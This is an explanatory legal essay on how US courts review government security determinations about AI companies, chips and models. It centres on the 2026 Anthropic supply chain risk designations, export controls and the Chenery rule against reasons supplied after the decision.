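# Court Review and Reasoned Explanation of Government AI Security Decisions

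## What an AI security determination is and how courts review agency decisions

A security determination is a formal government finding, with legal consequences, that a product, company or transaction poses a security risk. A supplier may lose its military contracts, for example, or a chipmaker may need a license to export. US officials now make these findings about AI chips, AI models and the companies behind them. American law usually requires officials to explain these decisions, and the affected company can usually ask a judge to decide whether the explanation is adequate.

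The difficulty is that an official with a security worry acts first and gives the full reasons later, sometimes only in court. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using the products of Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models. A little over an hour later, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth posted that he was directing his department (the Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose product someone could use to subvert government systems. In the following days, the law firm Venable told contractors in its alert *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* that the legal basis "remains unclear." The department's reasons appear in a four-page memorandum by Under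 Secretary Emil Michael, dated March 2. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic did not see the formal determination papers until after it had sued.

In contract negotiations, Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon wanted a right to "all lawful uses." The Pentagon then issued two designations dated March 3, 2026, under different statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California set one aside. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by a 2–1 vote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's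 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

### The kinds of determination that reach AI

Supply chain exclusions keep a supplier's product out of government systems. Congress wrote the older of the two powers, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252), in 2010, out of concern that a globalized technology industry had left military networks open to attack. It covers national security systems, such as those that run weapons, intelligence work or military command. The newer power, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Section 4713), comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and is broader. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that the Pentagon can use it across its information technology purchases,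 including products in which the technology is embedded or incidental. Section 3252 concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary," while Section 4713 concerns the same acts by "any person." Under either law, the official in charge must first determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The leading AI example is the two designations of March 3, 2026, one under each statute.

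Under export controls, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can require a license before a company ships a given technology to a given country, either by a rule for a whole industry or by a letter to one firm. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, that it would need a license to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia disclosed the order in a securities filing six days later, along with the government's stated reason, a risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. By July the government had changed course, and Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licenses.

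Each year, under a provision called Section 1260H, the Pentagon must publish a list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. A listed company cannot contract with the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security, and it loses access to certain Energy Department money. *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* (Stan, 2026) counts 188 companies on the June 10, 2026 list. Several build AI, including Alibaba, Baidu and the facial recognition firm CloudWalk. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) justifies Baidu's listing in two sentences, on the grounds that the company is indirectly affiliated with the agency that oversees China's state-owned companies and affiliated with the industry ministry. The notice gives no evidence for either claim. Congress first required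 a published justification for each company in amendments it passed in 2024, and the January 2025 list gave none.

Bans on particular apps or models limit what officials may run on government machines. Congress sometimes imposes them by statute, as it did in December 2022 when it ordered TikTok off federal devices. Agencies can also impose them without Congress, within hours. On February 27, 2026, the day of the president's post, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize a Claude model. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic because the president had ordered it. None of these agencies had made its own security finding at that point; they were carrying out the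 president's order. After Judge Lin temporarily blocked the order in March, the General Services Administration announced that it was restoring the earlier arrangements, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

The government can refuse to use a product without making a security determination. It may choose its suppliers much as any customer does, and both sides in the California case accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. A security determination goes further because it is an official finding that the company poses a danger. Other agencies, contractors and customers may then have to act on that finding, or may choose to.

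### How a court reviews an agency's decision

People usually challenge agency decisions in court under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which Congress passed in 1946. Under it, a judge must set aside agency action that is arbitrary or capricious, exceeds the agency's legal authority, or skips a procedure the law requires. Hegseth's post of February 27 also forbade any company doing business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Government lawyers conceded that no statute gave him that power, so that part of the post failed for lack of authority, whatever his reasons were. Some security decisions fall outside the APA, and others must be challenged in a designated court. Challenges to Section 4713 exclusions, for example, go straight to the D.C. Circuit.

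A plaintiff under the APA can normally challenge only final agency action. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the agency must have completed its decision-making, and legal consequences must flow from the result. A draft or a staff recommendation does not qualify. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had to decide whether a post on X does. The government argued that Hegseth could not have meant his words literally, since he lacked the power to give such an order. Judge Lin disagreed. The post came from the head of the department, it took effect "immediately," and a contractor that kept dealing with Anthropic would have been violating it. She cited a 2003 ruling in which the D.C. Circuit had treated an Environmental Protection Agency press release as a binding rule. Her practical objection seems stronger. If an official's lack of authority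 kept an order from being final, the clearest abuses would be the hardest to challenge. She found it a close call whether another sentence in the post, which directed the department to make the designation, was final. She left that question open because the formal designation that followed failed anyway.

Once a case is properly in court, the judge decides it without a trial, by reading the administrative record. The agency compiles and certifies this record, which contains the documents it had before it when it made its decision. Judges consider outside evidence only for narrow purposes. Judge Lin accepted a declaration from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, on how Claude models reach military networks and who tests them, because the record did not cover the subject and she needed the background. She added that she would have reached the same result without the declaration.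 The government had also relied on it in its argument about testing.

An agency's findings of fact need only "substantial evidence," meaning as much as a reasonable person might accept as adequate. Judge Bradley Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, showed how little evidence can be enough. The Pentagon had listed the drone maker DJI as a Chinese military company partly because it found that DJI was knowingly receiving Chinese government assistance through programs tied to military planning. The main evidence was a news article reporting that China's economic planning commission had recognized DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers," and that such centers enjoy subsidies and tax breaks. DJI objected that this proved it was eligible for benefits, not that it had received any. Garcia's panel found the inference reasonable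 and upheld the finding, though DJI won on a separate finding whose explanation the Pentagon had blacked out.

Even when evidence supports a decision, a court can strike it down if the agency did not reason its way from that evidence to the result. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Transportation Department had ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic seat belts. In 1981, under a new president, its safety agency canceled the requirement, reasoning that nearly all manufacturers would choose automatic belts that passengers could detach, so the gain in safety was doubtful. The Supreme Court held the cancellation arbitrary. All nine justices agreed that the central flaw was the agency's failure to consider requiring airbags, which would have avoided the problem with detachable belts.

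Justice Byron White's opinion gave the test that courts still use. An agency's decision is normally arbitrary and capricious if the agency

1. relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
2. entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
3. offered an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it; or
4. offered an explanation so implausible that neither a difference in view nor agency expertise could account for it.

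White was writing about a rule for a whole industry, but courts apply the same test to decisions about a single company. The test is deferential: a judge may not overturn a decision for being unwise, and when an agency loses, it is often because it left something out. Several of Judge Lin's findings about the Pentagon fit White's categories. The record contained nothing on the department's own testing of each Claude model before use, or on why that testing would miss a hidden defect, which looks like the second failure. She also found it hard to believe that Anthropic was a potential saboteur when, days earlier, Hegseth had threatened to declare it essential to national security and compel it to keep supplying the military. That finding is close to the fourth. The D.C. Circuit reviewed much the same reasons and found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion, which shows that judges can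 agree on the test but disagree about how much an agency had to explain.

### Why agencies must give reasons, and why security agencies resist

The first purpose is accountability. When the Supreme Court rejected the official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the requirement to give reasons is meant to make agencies offer "genuine justifications for important decisions," which courts and the public can then examine. Congress had the same concern in Section 3252, which requires the Secretary to send congressional committees a discussion of the less intrusive measures he considered and why he rejected them.

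Having to give reasons also makes officials consider alternatives, since they can't explain why a milder measure would fail without first thinking of one. Hegseth's papers repeated the statutory phrase that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available but did not discuss any, and Judge Lin inferred that he had never made the reasoned judgment Congress required. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer also argued in "Giving Reasons" (1995) that a reason is more general than the decision it supports, so whoever gives it takes on some commitment to decide similar cases the same way. For example, if an AI company is a supply chain risk because it could ship an altered model, the same reason applies to every other AI company that ships models.

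The last purpose is to give a court something to review. If a judge has to guess why an agency acted, she is either approving the decision blindly or inventing a justification for it.

Security agencies have good reasons to be reluctant to explain their decisions fully. A full explanation can expose a source, such as an informant or an intercepted message, and the agency may then lose that source permanently. Preparing the explanation takes time, during which a compromised component may be doing damage. The explanation can also show an adversary which weakness the government has found, and the adversary will then switch to another. Congress has allowed for these concerns. Section 4713 lets an agency head delay notice to the supplier when an urgent national security interest demands it, and Section 3252 lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses. Schauer's point also applies here, since officials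 who expect to face unfamiliar threats may not want to be held to their earlier reasoning.

These concerns matter more in some cases than in others. In DJI's case, the Pentagon redacted its entire explanation of one finding and gave the full text only to the court. In Anthropic's California case, the government filed the whole record on the public docket, and Judge Lin saw no evidence that sensitive information had kept the government from giving notice earlier.

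The most important secrecy rules govern classification, the system by which officials restrict information whose release would harm national security. The modern framework comes from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. It has three levels: "confidential" for information whose disclosure could be expected to damage national security, "secret" for serious damage, and "top secret" for exceptionally grave damage. The official who classifies information must be able to identify or describe the harm, and may not classify it to hide a violation of law or avoid embarrassment. To read it, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know," which the government decides. So a clearance alone does not entitle a company to see classified evidence against it. Anthropic had held a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, but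 that would not have given it the right to see a classified case for excluding it, had there been one.

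## Which AI security determinations a court can review

A judge can weigh the government's reasons or look at its secret evidence only if she is allowed to hear the case. Under the APA, a company can challenge only a final decision made by an agency. Congress must not have barred the suit or sent it to a different court. The law must also give the judge some standard to apply, because the APA excludes decisions that Congress left entirely to an official's discretion. The government can do much the same thing to an AI company in several ways, and under these rules a court may be able to review some of them but not others.

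### When a social media post is a final decision

Officials announced much of the action against Anthropic in posts. Judge Lin held that Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic was final, partly because of how the Pentagon could enforce it. The department has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could quietly deny new contracts to companies that ignored the ban, without any formal proceeding. Several law firms had already told clients that it might be best to reevaluate their relationship with Anthropic. Judge Lin also relied on a 2019 appeals court ruling that treated Park Service orders to herring fishermen as final because nobody had suggested that the fishermen were free to disobey.

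In court, Justice Department lawyers tried to narrow Hegseth's post, telling Judge Lin that the directives would not stop contractors from using Claude on work for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But they would not agree to an injunction against the ban, and Hegseth had still not withdrawn it six months later. Lin had good reason to rely on the post, because a contractor deciding in early March whether to drop Claude could read it but could not read a brief the government had not yet filed.

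Judge Lin left open whether the sentence in Hegseth's post directing his department to designate Anthropic was also final. Lawyers at the time could not tell whether it was a decision. Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean* read it as apparently final, but found no sign that the department had carried it out. Anthropic argued that Hegseth had told the department to make the designation, not to consider making one, and that only the paperwork remained. The government replied that legal consequences followed only from the formal process. The answer could matter a great deal in another case, because if the post was the decision, the Michael memo came three days after it, and a court would have trouble treating the memo as the reason for the decision.

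Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the same test to the agencies that dropped Claude to obey the president's post. The agencies argued that this was only "internal IT housekeeping." The court found that eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, had issued final orders, because Anthropic had lost each of them as a customer and could not seek its future business. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced his department's order by reposting the president's message on X and adding that the Treasury was "terminating all use of Anthropic products." The agencies had violated a provision of the APA that forbids orders and sanctions the law does not authorize.

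Anthropic lost this claim against five other agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because the record showed only interim steps. Veterans Affairs, for example, had suspended access "until further guidance is received." This distinction follows from the legal test, but it leaves a gap in court review, because a supplier loses the same sales during a suspension as it would under a final decision.

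A post is most likely to be reviewable when the head of an agency writes it, it takes effect at once, and people outside the agency must obey it or lose business. A post that announces a plan or opens a review is probably not reviewable.

### Orders from the president

These events began with a post from President Trump, and the APA does not cover the president's actions. The Supreme Court settled this in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). Massachusetts sued under the APA after losing a House seat following the 1990 census, because the Commerce Department had counted federal employees stationed overseas, most of them military, in their home states. The Court held that the Commerce Secretary's report was not final, since the president still had to send the figures to Congress. It also held that the president is not an "agency" under the APA, because Congress had not clearly said that he was.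 His actions can still be challenged under the Constitution.

A president who bars an AI company therefore owes no explanation under the APA. A judge has no administrative record to review and cannot ask whether the president overlooked an important aspect of the problem. *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) later narrowed the constitutional route as well. The Court held that a claim that the president exceeded his authority under a statute is not, by itself, a constitutional claim. Judge Lin relied on *Dalton* when she rejected Anthropic's argument that the president had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. She found that Anthropic's passing citation of four procurement statutes did not show that he had clearly exceeded his powers.

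Anthropic obtained relief from the president's directive by suing the agencies that carried it out. Steel companies used the same approach in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), defeating President Truman's seizure of their mills by suing his Commerce Secretary. On March 26, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) issued a preliminary injunction barring the agencies from taking any action to "implement, effectuate, or further the purposes of" the directive. In August, Judge Lin ruled that the agencies had violated the Constitution by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech and giving it no chance to respond.

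Constitutional claims also let a judge consider evidence outside the administrative record. On these claims, Lin could consider sworn statements from Anthropic's executives, including an account of the February 24 meeting at which Hegseth threatened the designation. A court may examine the government's motives more closely when a company has a good constitutional claim than it would under the APA. A company without such a claim has few grounds for challenging a president's order.

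### Section 3252 and the bar on review

Under Section 3252, the Secretary of Defense can exclude a supplier and limit disclosure of the basis for the exclusion. To limit disclosure, he must find in writing that revealing the information would pose a greater risk to national security than withholding it. Once he makes that finding, subsection (c) of the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* bars review of an action taken "under such authority" in "a bid protest" at the Government Accountability Office "or in any Federal court." On a plain reading, a Secretary who withholds his reasons also prevents a court from reviewing them.

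The bar can be read more narrowly in at least two ways. Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, pointed out that "such authority" may mean only the power to limit disclosure, mentioned just before it in the same sentence. A court could then review the exclusion, but not the decision to keep the reasons secret. The Pentagon's procurement rules (DFARS) repeat the bar and mention only the authority to limit disclosure, which slightly supports this reading. The objection is that the bar would then have almost no effect, since an excluded company cares much more about challenging its exclusion than the secrecy around it.

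The other narrow reading depends on the words "bid protest." A bid protest is a complaint by a company that competed, or wanted to compete, for a government contract. Companies can bring one to the Government Accountability Office, which is Congress's auditor, or to the Court of Federal Claims. Congress may therefore have meant Section 3252 to bar only bid protests, in either place. Section 4713 supports this reading because it bars all "administrative review or judicial review" and lists bid protests in either place as an example. Section 3252 has the language about bid protests but not the broader ban.

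Judge Lin did not have to choose between these readings. The government mentioned the power to limit disclosure only to argue that it had given Anthropic all the process it was due, and she rejected that argument. A future Secretary who expects to lose in court has a reason to limit disclosure formally. He would still have to give his reasons to congressional committees, which might then be the only outsiders to see them.

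### Section 4713 and the D.C. Circuit

Federal law (41 U.S.C. § 1327) bars all administrative and judicial review of exclusions under Section 4713, and of anything an agency does to implement them, except through a petition to the D.C. Circuit. Another exception preserves ordinary contract disputes. The same rules cover government-wide orders to exclude or remove a supplier's products. A company has 60 days after the government notifies it to file a petition, and only the Supreme Court can review the D.C. Circuit's decision. These provisions are set to expire on December 31, 2033.

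The D.C. Circuit must hold an exclusion unlawful if it finds that the exclusion

1. is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise contrary to law;
2. violates a constitutional right;
3. exceeds the agency's authority under the statute;
4. lacks substantial support in the administrative record as a whole, or in classified information that the government gave the court; or
5. did not follow the procedures the law requires.

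These grounds closely resemble the APA's, so the channel does not by itself mean weaker review. Under the APA, a court expects to see what was before the agency, including evidence against the decision, but Section 1327 defines the record as the information the official "relied upon." An official could read that phrase to exclude a document he saw but disregarded. The government must give the company the unclassified part of the record but shows the classified part only to the court.

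Anthropic petitioned on March 9, five days after it received notice. Congress may not have foreseen a case like this one. Section 1327 allows a petition against a "covered procurement action," such as excluding a supplier from a particular purchase, but Hegseth had made a general finding that buying AI from Anthropic was a risk. If that finding was not itself a procurement action, the company might have had to wait for one before it could petition, and no other court could have heard its case in the meantime. In its April 8 order, the D.C. Circuit (2026) told both sides to brief whether it had jurisdiction and whether the government had taken specific procurement actions against Anthropic. The judges also noted that the Pentagon had canceled its contracts with the company and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. In September the panel denied the petitions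 on the merits, which a federal court may do only if it has jurisdiction.

The April order also left open whether the D.C. Circuit can suspend an exclusion while it considers a petition. The government suggested that Section 1327 gives the court no such power, but the judges refused a stay on other grounds, weighing the financial harm to one company against judicial management of the military's AI supply during a war. The exclusion therefore stayed in force for the six and a half months the case took. In California, Anthropic won a preliminary injunction 17 days after it sued.

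The split between courts also limits what a challenger gains by winning in one of them. Judge Lin could set aside the Section 3252 designation, but she had no power over the one under Section 4713. The government's appeal from her March injunction had been on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Decisions left to an official's discretion

Courts cannot review some decisions because Congress gave judges no standard for evaluating them. The leading security case is *Webster v. Doe* (1988). In 1982 the CIA dismissed a covert electronics technician after he told a security officer that he was gay. The National Security Act allowed the Director to dismiss an employee whenever he "shall deem such termination necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States." The Supreme Court read "deem" to require only that the Director think the dismissal advisable, so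 courts could not review under the APA whether it actually was. But the Court allowed the technician's constitutional claims to proceed, because Congress must be clear if it wants to bar courts from hearing such claims.

The supply chain laws are worded differently. Under Section 3252, the Secretary must determine that an exclusion *is* necessary. Congress also defined supply chain risk and prescribed steps that the Secretary must take first, so a judge has something to apply, however much she defers to his judgment. Reviewability is hardly in question under Section 4713, because Congress itself listed the grounds of review. The rule on constitutional claims matters more for Section 3252(c). Its bar on review does not mention the Constitution, so an excluded company could argue that its retaliation or due process claims survive even if the Secretary formally withholds his reasons.

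The government has the most discretion when it decides whom to trust or what to buy. If the Pentagon had let its contracts with Anthropic lapse and said nothing about risk, the company would have had much less to challenge. Security clearance decisions are also largely unreviewable. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not review the substance of a clearance denial, and courts have generally applied the same rule to themselves.

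### Export controls and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

Companies get less court review of export controls than of any other formal power in this field. In 50 U.S.C. § 4821, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress exempted export control functions from the APA's rulemaking procedures and judicial review provisions, except for penalties. When Nvidia learned in April 2025 that it needed a license to sell its H20 chips to China, it could not have sued on the ground that the decision was arbitrary or that the evidence was weak.

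A company can still argue that the Commerce Department had no power to act at all, but that argument is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese yarn maker challenged its placement on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. The department had listed the firm over alleged forced labor in Xinjiang, and the firm argued that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 did not cover human rights abuses. Because the firm could not use the APA, it had to show that the department had plainly violated a clear limit in the statute. The D.C. Circuit found that the firm was unlikely to succeed.

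On June 12, 2026, the department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of the company's Mythos 5 model. The government restored both models on July 1. The trigger was apparently Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Transformer called the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release.

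That would be a promising complaint under the APA, but a court probably would not hear it against an export control. The same goes for the legal objections. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's Executive Power Blog examined the idea that the order relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner, even inside the United States, as an export to that person's country. That idea is difficult to support because the answers a model might give do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that merely potential access is not a release. The department could have put the models on its control list instead, but in May 2025 the bureau had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for them. An agency that departs from its earlier view without explanation often loses under the APA, but here Anthropic would have had to show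 that the department had clearly gone beyond the statute, which is much harder.

It could have claimed retaliation for speech, since Congress did not clearly exclude constitutional claims. The February 27 posts were already public evidence of hostility. But the government could have argued from the jailbreak report that it would have acted anyway, and a court might well have accepted that.

The episode also lasted only 19 days, about as long as Anthropic had waited for its injunction in March. If the government lifts a restriction while a suit over it is pending, the suit can become moot, meaning that the court has nothing left to decide. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court made it harder for the government to end a suit this way. The FBI had removed a man from the No Fly List while he was suing over it, and the Court let his case continue because the government had not shown that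 it would refrain from putting him back for the same reasons. An AI company could make the same argument about a withdrawn export order.

### The voluntary framework

The government has also begun to influence the release of AI models without issuing orders to the companies. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that Section 3 directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, and then to design a framework through which developers can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. Developers would give the government access to qualifying models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting," and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*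 treats this as the order's most important clause.

The disclaimer also makes the framework hard to challenge. If a developer may refuse, a finding that its model qualifies has no legal consequences, so there is no final action. Just Security noted that the president invoked no statute that could support a permit system, and predicted that courts would quickly block one. That is probably right about an open requirement, but it is less help to a company that receives an informal request. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that the government had vetted. Because OpenAI complied, there was no order for a court to set aside. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*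 calls the framework voluntary "in name only," and the Lawfare article reached a similar view.

Courts sometimes examine whether a government request is really coercion. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship, although the state called it advice. A developer could argue that the June export order showed what might happen to a company that refused a request. It would have to establish that releasing a model is protected speech, which courts have not settled, and be willing to sue the government whose goodwill it depends on.

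The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. In early November it was still refusing to release information, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. That refusal is easier to challenge in court than the framework itself. A challenge to the framework would require an AI company to sue, but under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request agency records and sue if the agency withholds them. The judge then decides whether an exemption applies without the usual deference to the agency. Properly classified benchmarks and many internal drafts would stay secret, and the act does not cover the White House staff who advise the president. But a final document that tells companies how an agency will treat their models is harder to withhold.

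The table sets out the main routes. In each row the government can also withhold properly classified material.

| Determination | Statute | Court | Standard | May the government withhold its reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon exclusion from national security systems | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal district court, unless the bar in subsection (c) applies | APA review and constitutional claims | Yes, after a written finding, which also triggers the bar on review |
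| Exclusion from wider information technology purchases | 41 U.S.C. §§ 4713 and 1327 | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days of notice | Five grounds close to the APA's | In part; the company receives the unclassified record |
| Listing as a Chinese military company | Section 1260H | Federal district court | APA review and constitutional claims | In part; the Pentagon must publish a justification |
| Export license requirement | Export Control Reform Act, with the exemption in 50 U.S.C. § 4821 | Federal district court | Constitutional claims, or a clear violation of the statute | Yes; the APA does not require an explanation |
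| President's order to stop using a product | None in the case of Anthropic | Federal district court, in a suit against the agencies | Constitutional claims; APA review of the agencies' own final orders | Yes for the president; the agencies must produce a record |
| Finding under the voluntary framework | None; Executive Order 14409 | Probably none, unless the government coerces the company | Free speech claims, if available | Yes, subject to a Freedom of Information Act suit |

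## The rule against reasons supplied after the decision

A court that can hear a challenge must then decide which statement of the government's reasons to review. In a security case there may be several: a social media post on the day, a memo a few days later, a sworn declaration after the company sues, and a brief by Justice Department lawyers. American courts apply the Chenery rule, which lets them uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. A reason given later is a post hoc rationalization, and the judge must disregard it even if it is a good one.

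### The Chenery cases

The rule takes its name from C. T. Chenery, one of the managers of a utility holding company called Federal Water Service Corporation. Between 1937 and 1940, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganize the company, Chenery and his colleagues bought 12,407 of its preferred shares on the open market, at prices well below the book value of the new stock they expected to get in exchange. The SEC found no fraud, but it ordered them to give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4 percent interest. Its stated reason was that judges had long forbidden people in the managers' position to make such trades.

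In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the SEC had based its order on principles it believed judges had already established. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the Supreme Court, found that they had not. The SEC's lawyers also argued that the agency's long experience with reorganizations had taught it how much control managers had over their timing, and that this justified a strict rule. Frankfurter accepted that the SEC had the power to act on such concerns, but it had not relied on them when it issued the order. He wrote that a court must measure the agency's action by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done."

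The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result in 1945, this time relying on its experience. The Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. Justice Frank Murphy, who had dissented four years earlier, wrote the opinion. Lawyers usually quote his version of the rule, which is that a court must judge an agency's decision "solely by the grounds invoked by the agency." He added that the agency must state those grounds clearly enough that a judge need not guess at them.

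Courts do not apply this rule to other decision-makers. An appeals court will normally affirm a trial judge who reached the right result for the wrong reason, and courts uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never mentioned. Frankfurter explained that an appeals court can apply the correct law itself but cannot make a decision that belongs to someone else. He compared the agency to a jury. If a case depends on a fact that only a jury may find, and the jury has not found it, the appeals court cannot find it instead. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) goes further and traces the rule to the Constitution's limits on how Congress may delegate power.

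Frankfurter's argument applies especially to supply chain exclusions, because a judge who upheld one for a reason the Secretary had never adopted would be making the written determination in the Secretary's place.

### The record rule

The Chenery rule limits the reasons a court may consider. A companion rule limits the evidence, by confining the judge to the administrative record.

The leading case is *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). The Secretary of Transportation had approved a route for Interstate 40 that would take 26 acres of Overton Park, a public park in Memphis. A federal statute allowed this only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative, and the Secretary had made no formal findings on that question. When opponents sued, the government defended the approval with affidavits written for the lawsuit, and the lower courts relied on them. The Supreme Court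 rejected the affidavits as post hoc rationalizations and sent the case back for review on the full record "that was before the Secretary at the time he made his decision."

Two years later, the Supreme Court's *Camp, Comptroller of the Currency v. Pitts et al* (1973) dealt with an official who had given only a very short reason for his decision. The Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national banks, had turned down an application because he saw no need for another bank in the area. An appeals court wanted the trial judge to hear the whole matter afresh. The Supreme Court rejected this because review should center on "the administrative record already in existence." If the explanation was too thin to review, the judge could obtain affidavits or testimony from the officials to expand on it, but could not take new evidence on whether the area needed a bank.

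Judges cannot add to the evidence on their own initiative either. In *FPC v. Transcontinental Gas Pipe Line Corp.*, the Supreme Court held that an appeals court had exceeded its authority by ordering an investigation into whether there was really a gas shortage.

The record rule supports the Chenery rule. If an agency could keep adding documents, it could announce a reason and collect the support for it after someone sued. With a fixed file, a judge can check whether an official could have reasoned that way when the decision was made.

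### Explaining an old reason and adding a new one

In a brief written after the decision, the government may argue that the record supports the agency's stated reason, and may cite any page of the record to show it, but it may not supply a reason the agency did not give. The Supreme Court rejected the SEC's argument from experience on this ground in 1943, though it later accepted much the same argument once the agency had adopted it.

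Declarations by officials need more care, because a single declaration may both explain a reason the agency has already given and add one it never gave. Judges can accept the explanation, as the Court did in the bank case, but they have to read it critically, since by then the official knows what the agency needs to say to win. They must ignore the new reason, whatever the official's rank.

An agency cannot defend a decision with evidence that did not exist when it decided, even if that evidence supports the exact reason it gave, because nobody can have relied on it. In the Anthropic litigation, one of Emil Michael's declarations cited a news article, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government's own index dated the article to March 4, the day after the designation. The limit applies to companies too. Later evidence that a feared attack was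 impossible does not by itself prove that the fear was unreasonable when the agency acted.

It can be hard to tell a fuller version of an old reason from a new one. The Supreme Court (2020) had to make that distinction in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*, a case about DACA. The program let about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children work legally and protected them from deportation. In September 2017 Acting Secretary Elaine Duke ended it because the Attorney General had concluded that it was illegal. A federal judge in Washington found her explanation inadequate and gave the department a chance to issue a better one. In June 2018 her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memo that left Duke's decision in place and gave three reasons for it: DACA was illegal; even if it was not, its legality was doubtful enough that the department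 should end it; and ending it was good policy, partly because Congress ought to deal with the matter.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency in this position can either explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision, which may rest on new reasons but must follow the procedures for a new decision. Nielsen had chosen to explain, so she was limited to Duke's reason, and only the first of her three reasons matched it. Duke's memo did not contain the policy arguments. The point about legal doubt was closer, but the Court held that it was also new, because an agency that thinks a program is illegal presumably has to act, while one that merely has doubts may leave it alone.

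With Nielsen's memo excluded, the Court judged the decision on Duke's memo alone and found it arbitrary. Duke had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the work permits and other benefits. She had also ignored people's reliance on the program, around which they had built careers and families. Nielsen's memo did discuss that reliance.

Roberts gave two justifications for the rule beyond the one in *Chenery*. The rule makes officials accountable, since the public can respond to an agency's reasons only if it learns them when the agency acts. It also spares challengers and courts from "chas[ing] a moving target." An AI company accused of being able to shut down its model during a battle would answer with engineering evidence. If the government switched halfway through the case to an accusation about the company's investors, most of that evidence would be useless.

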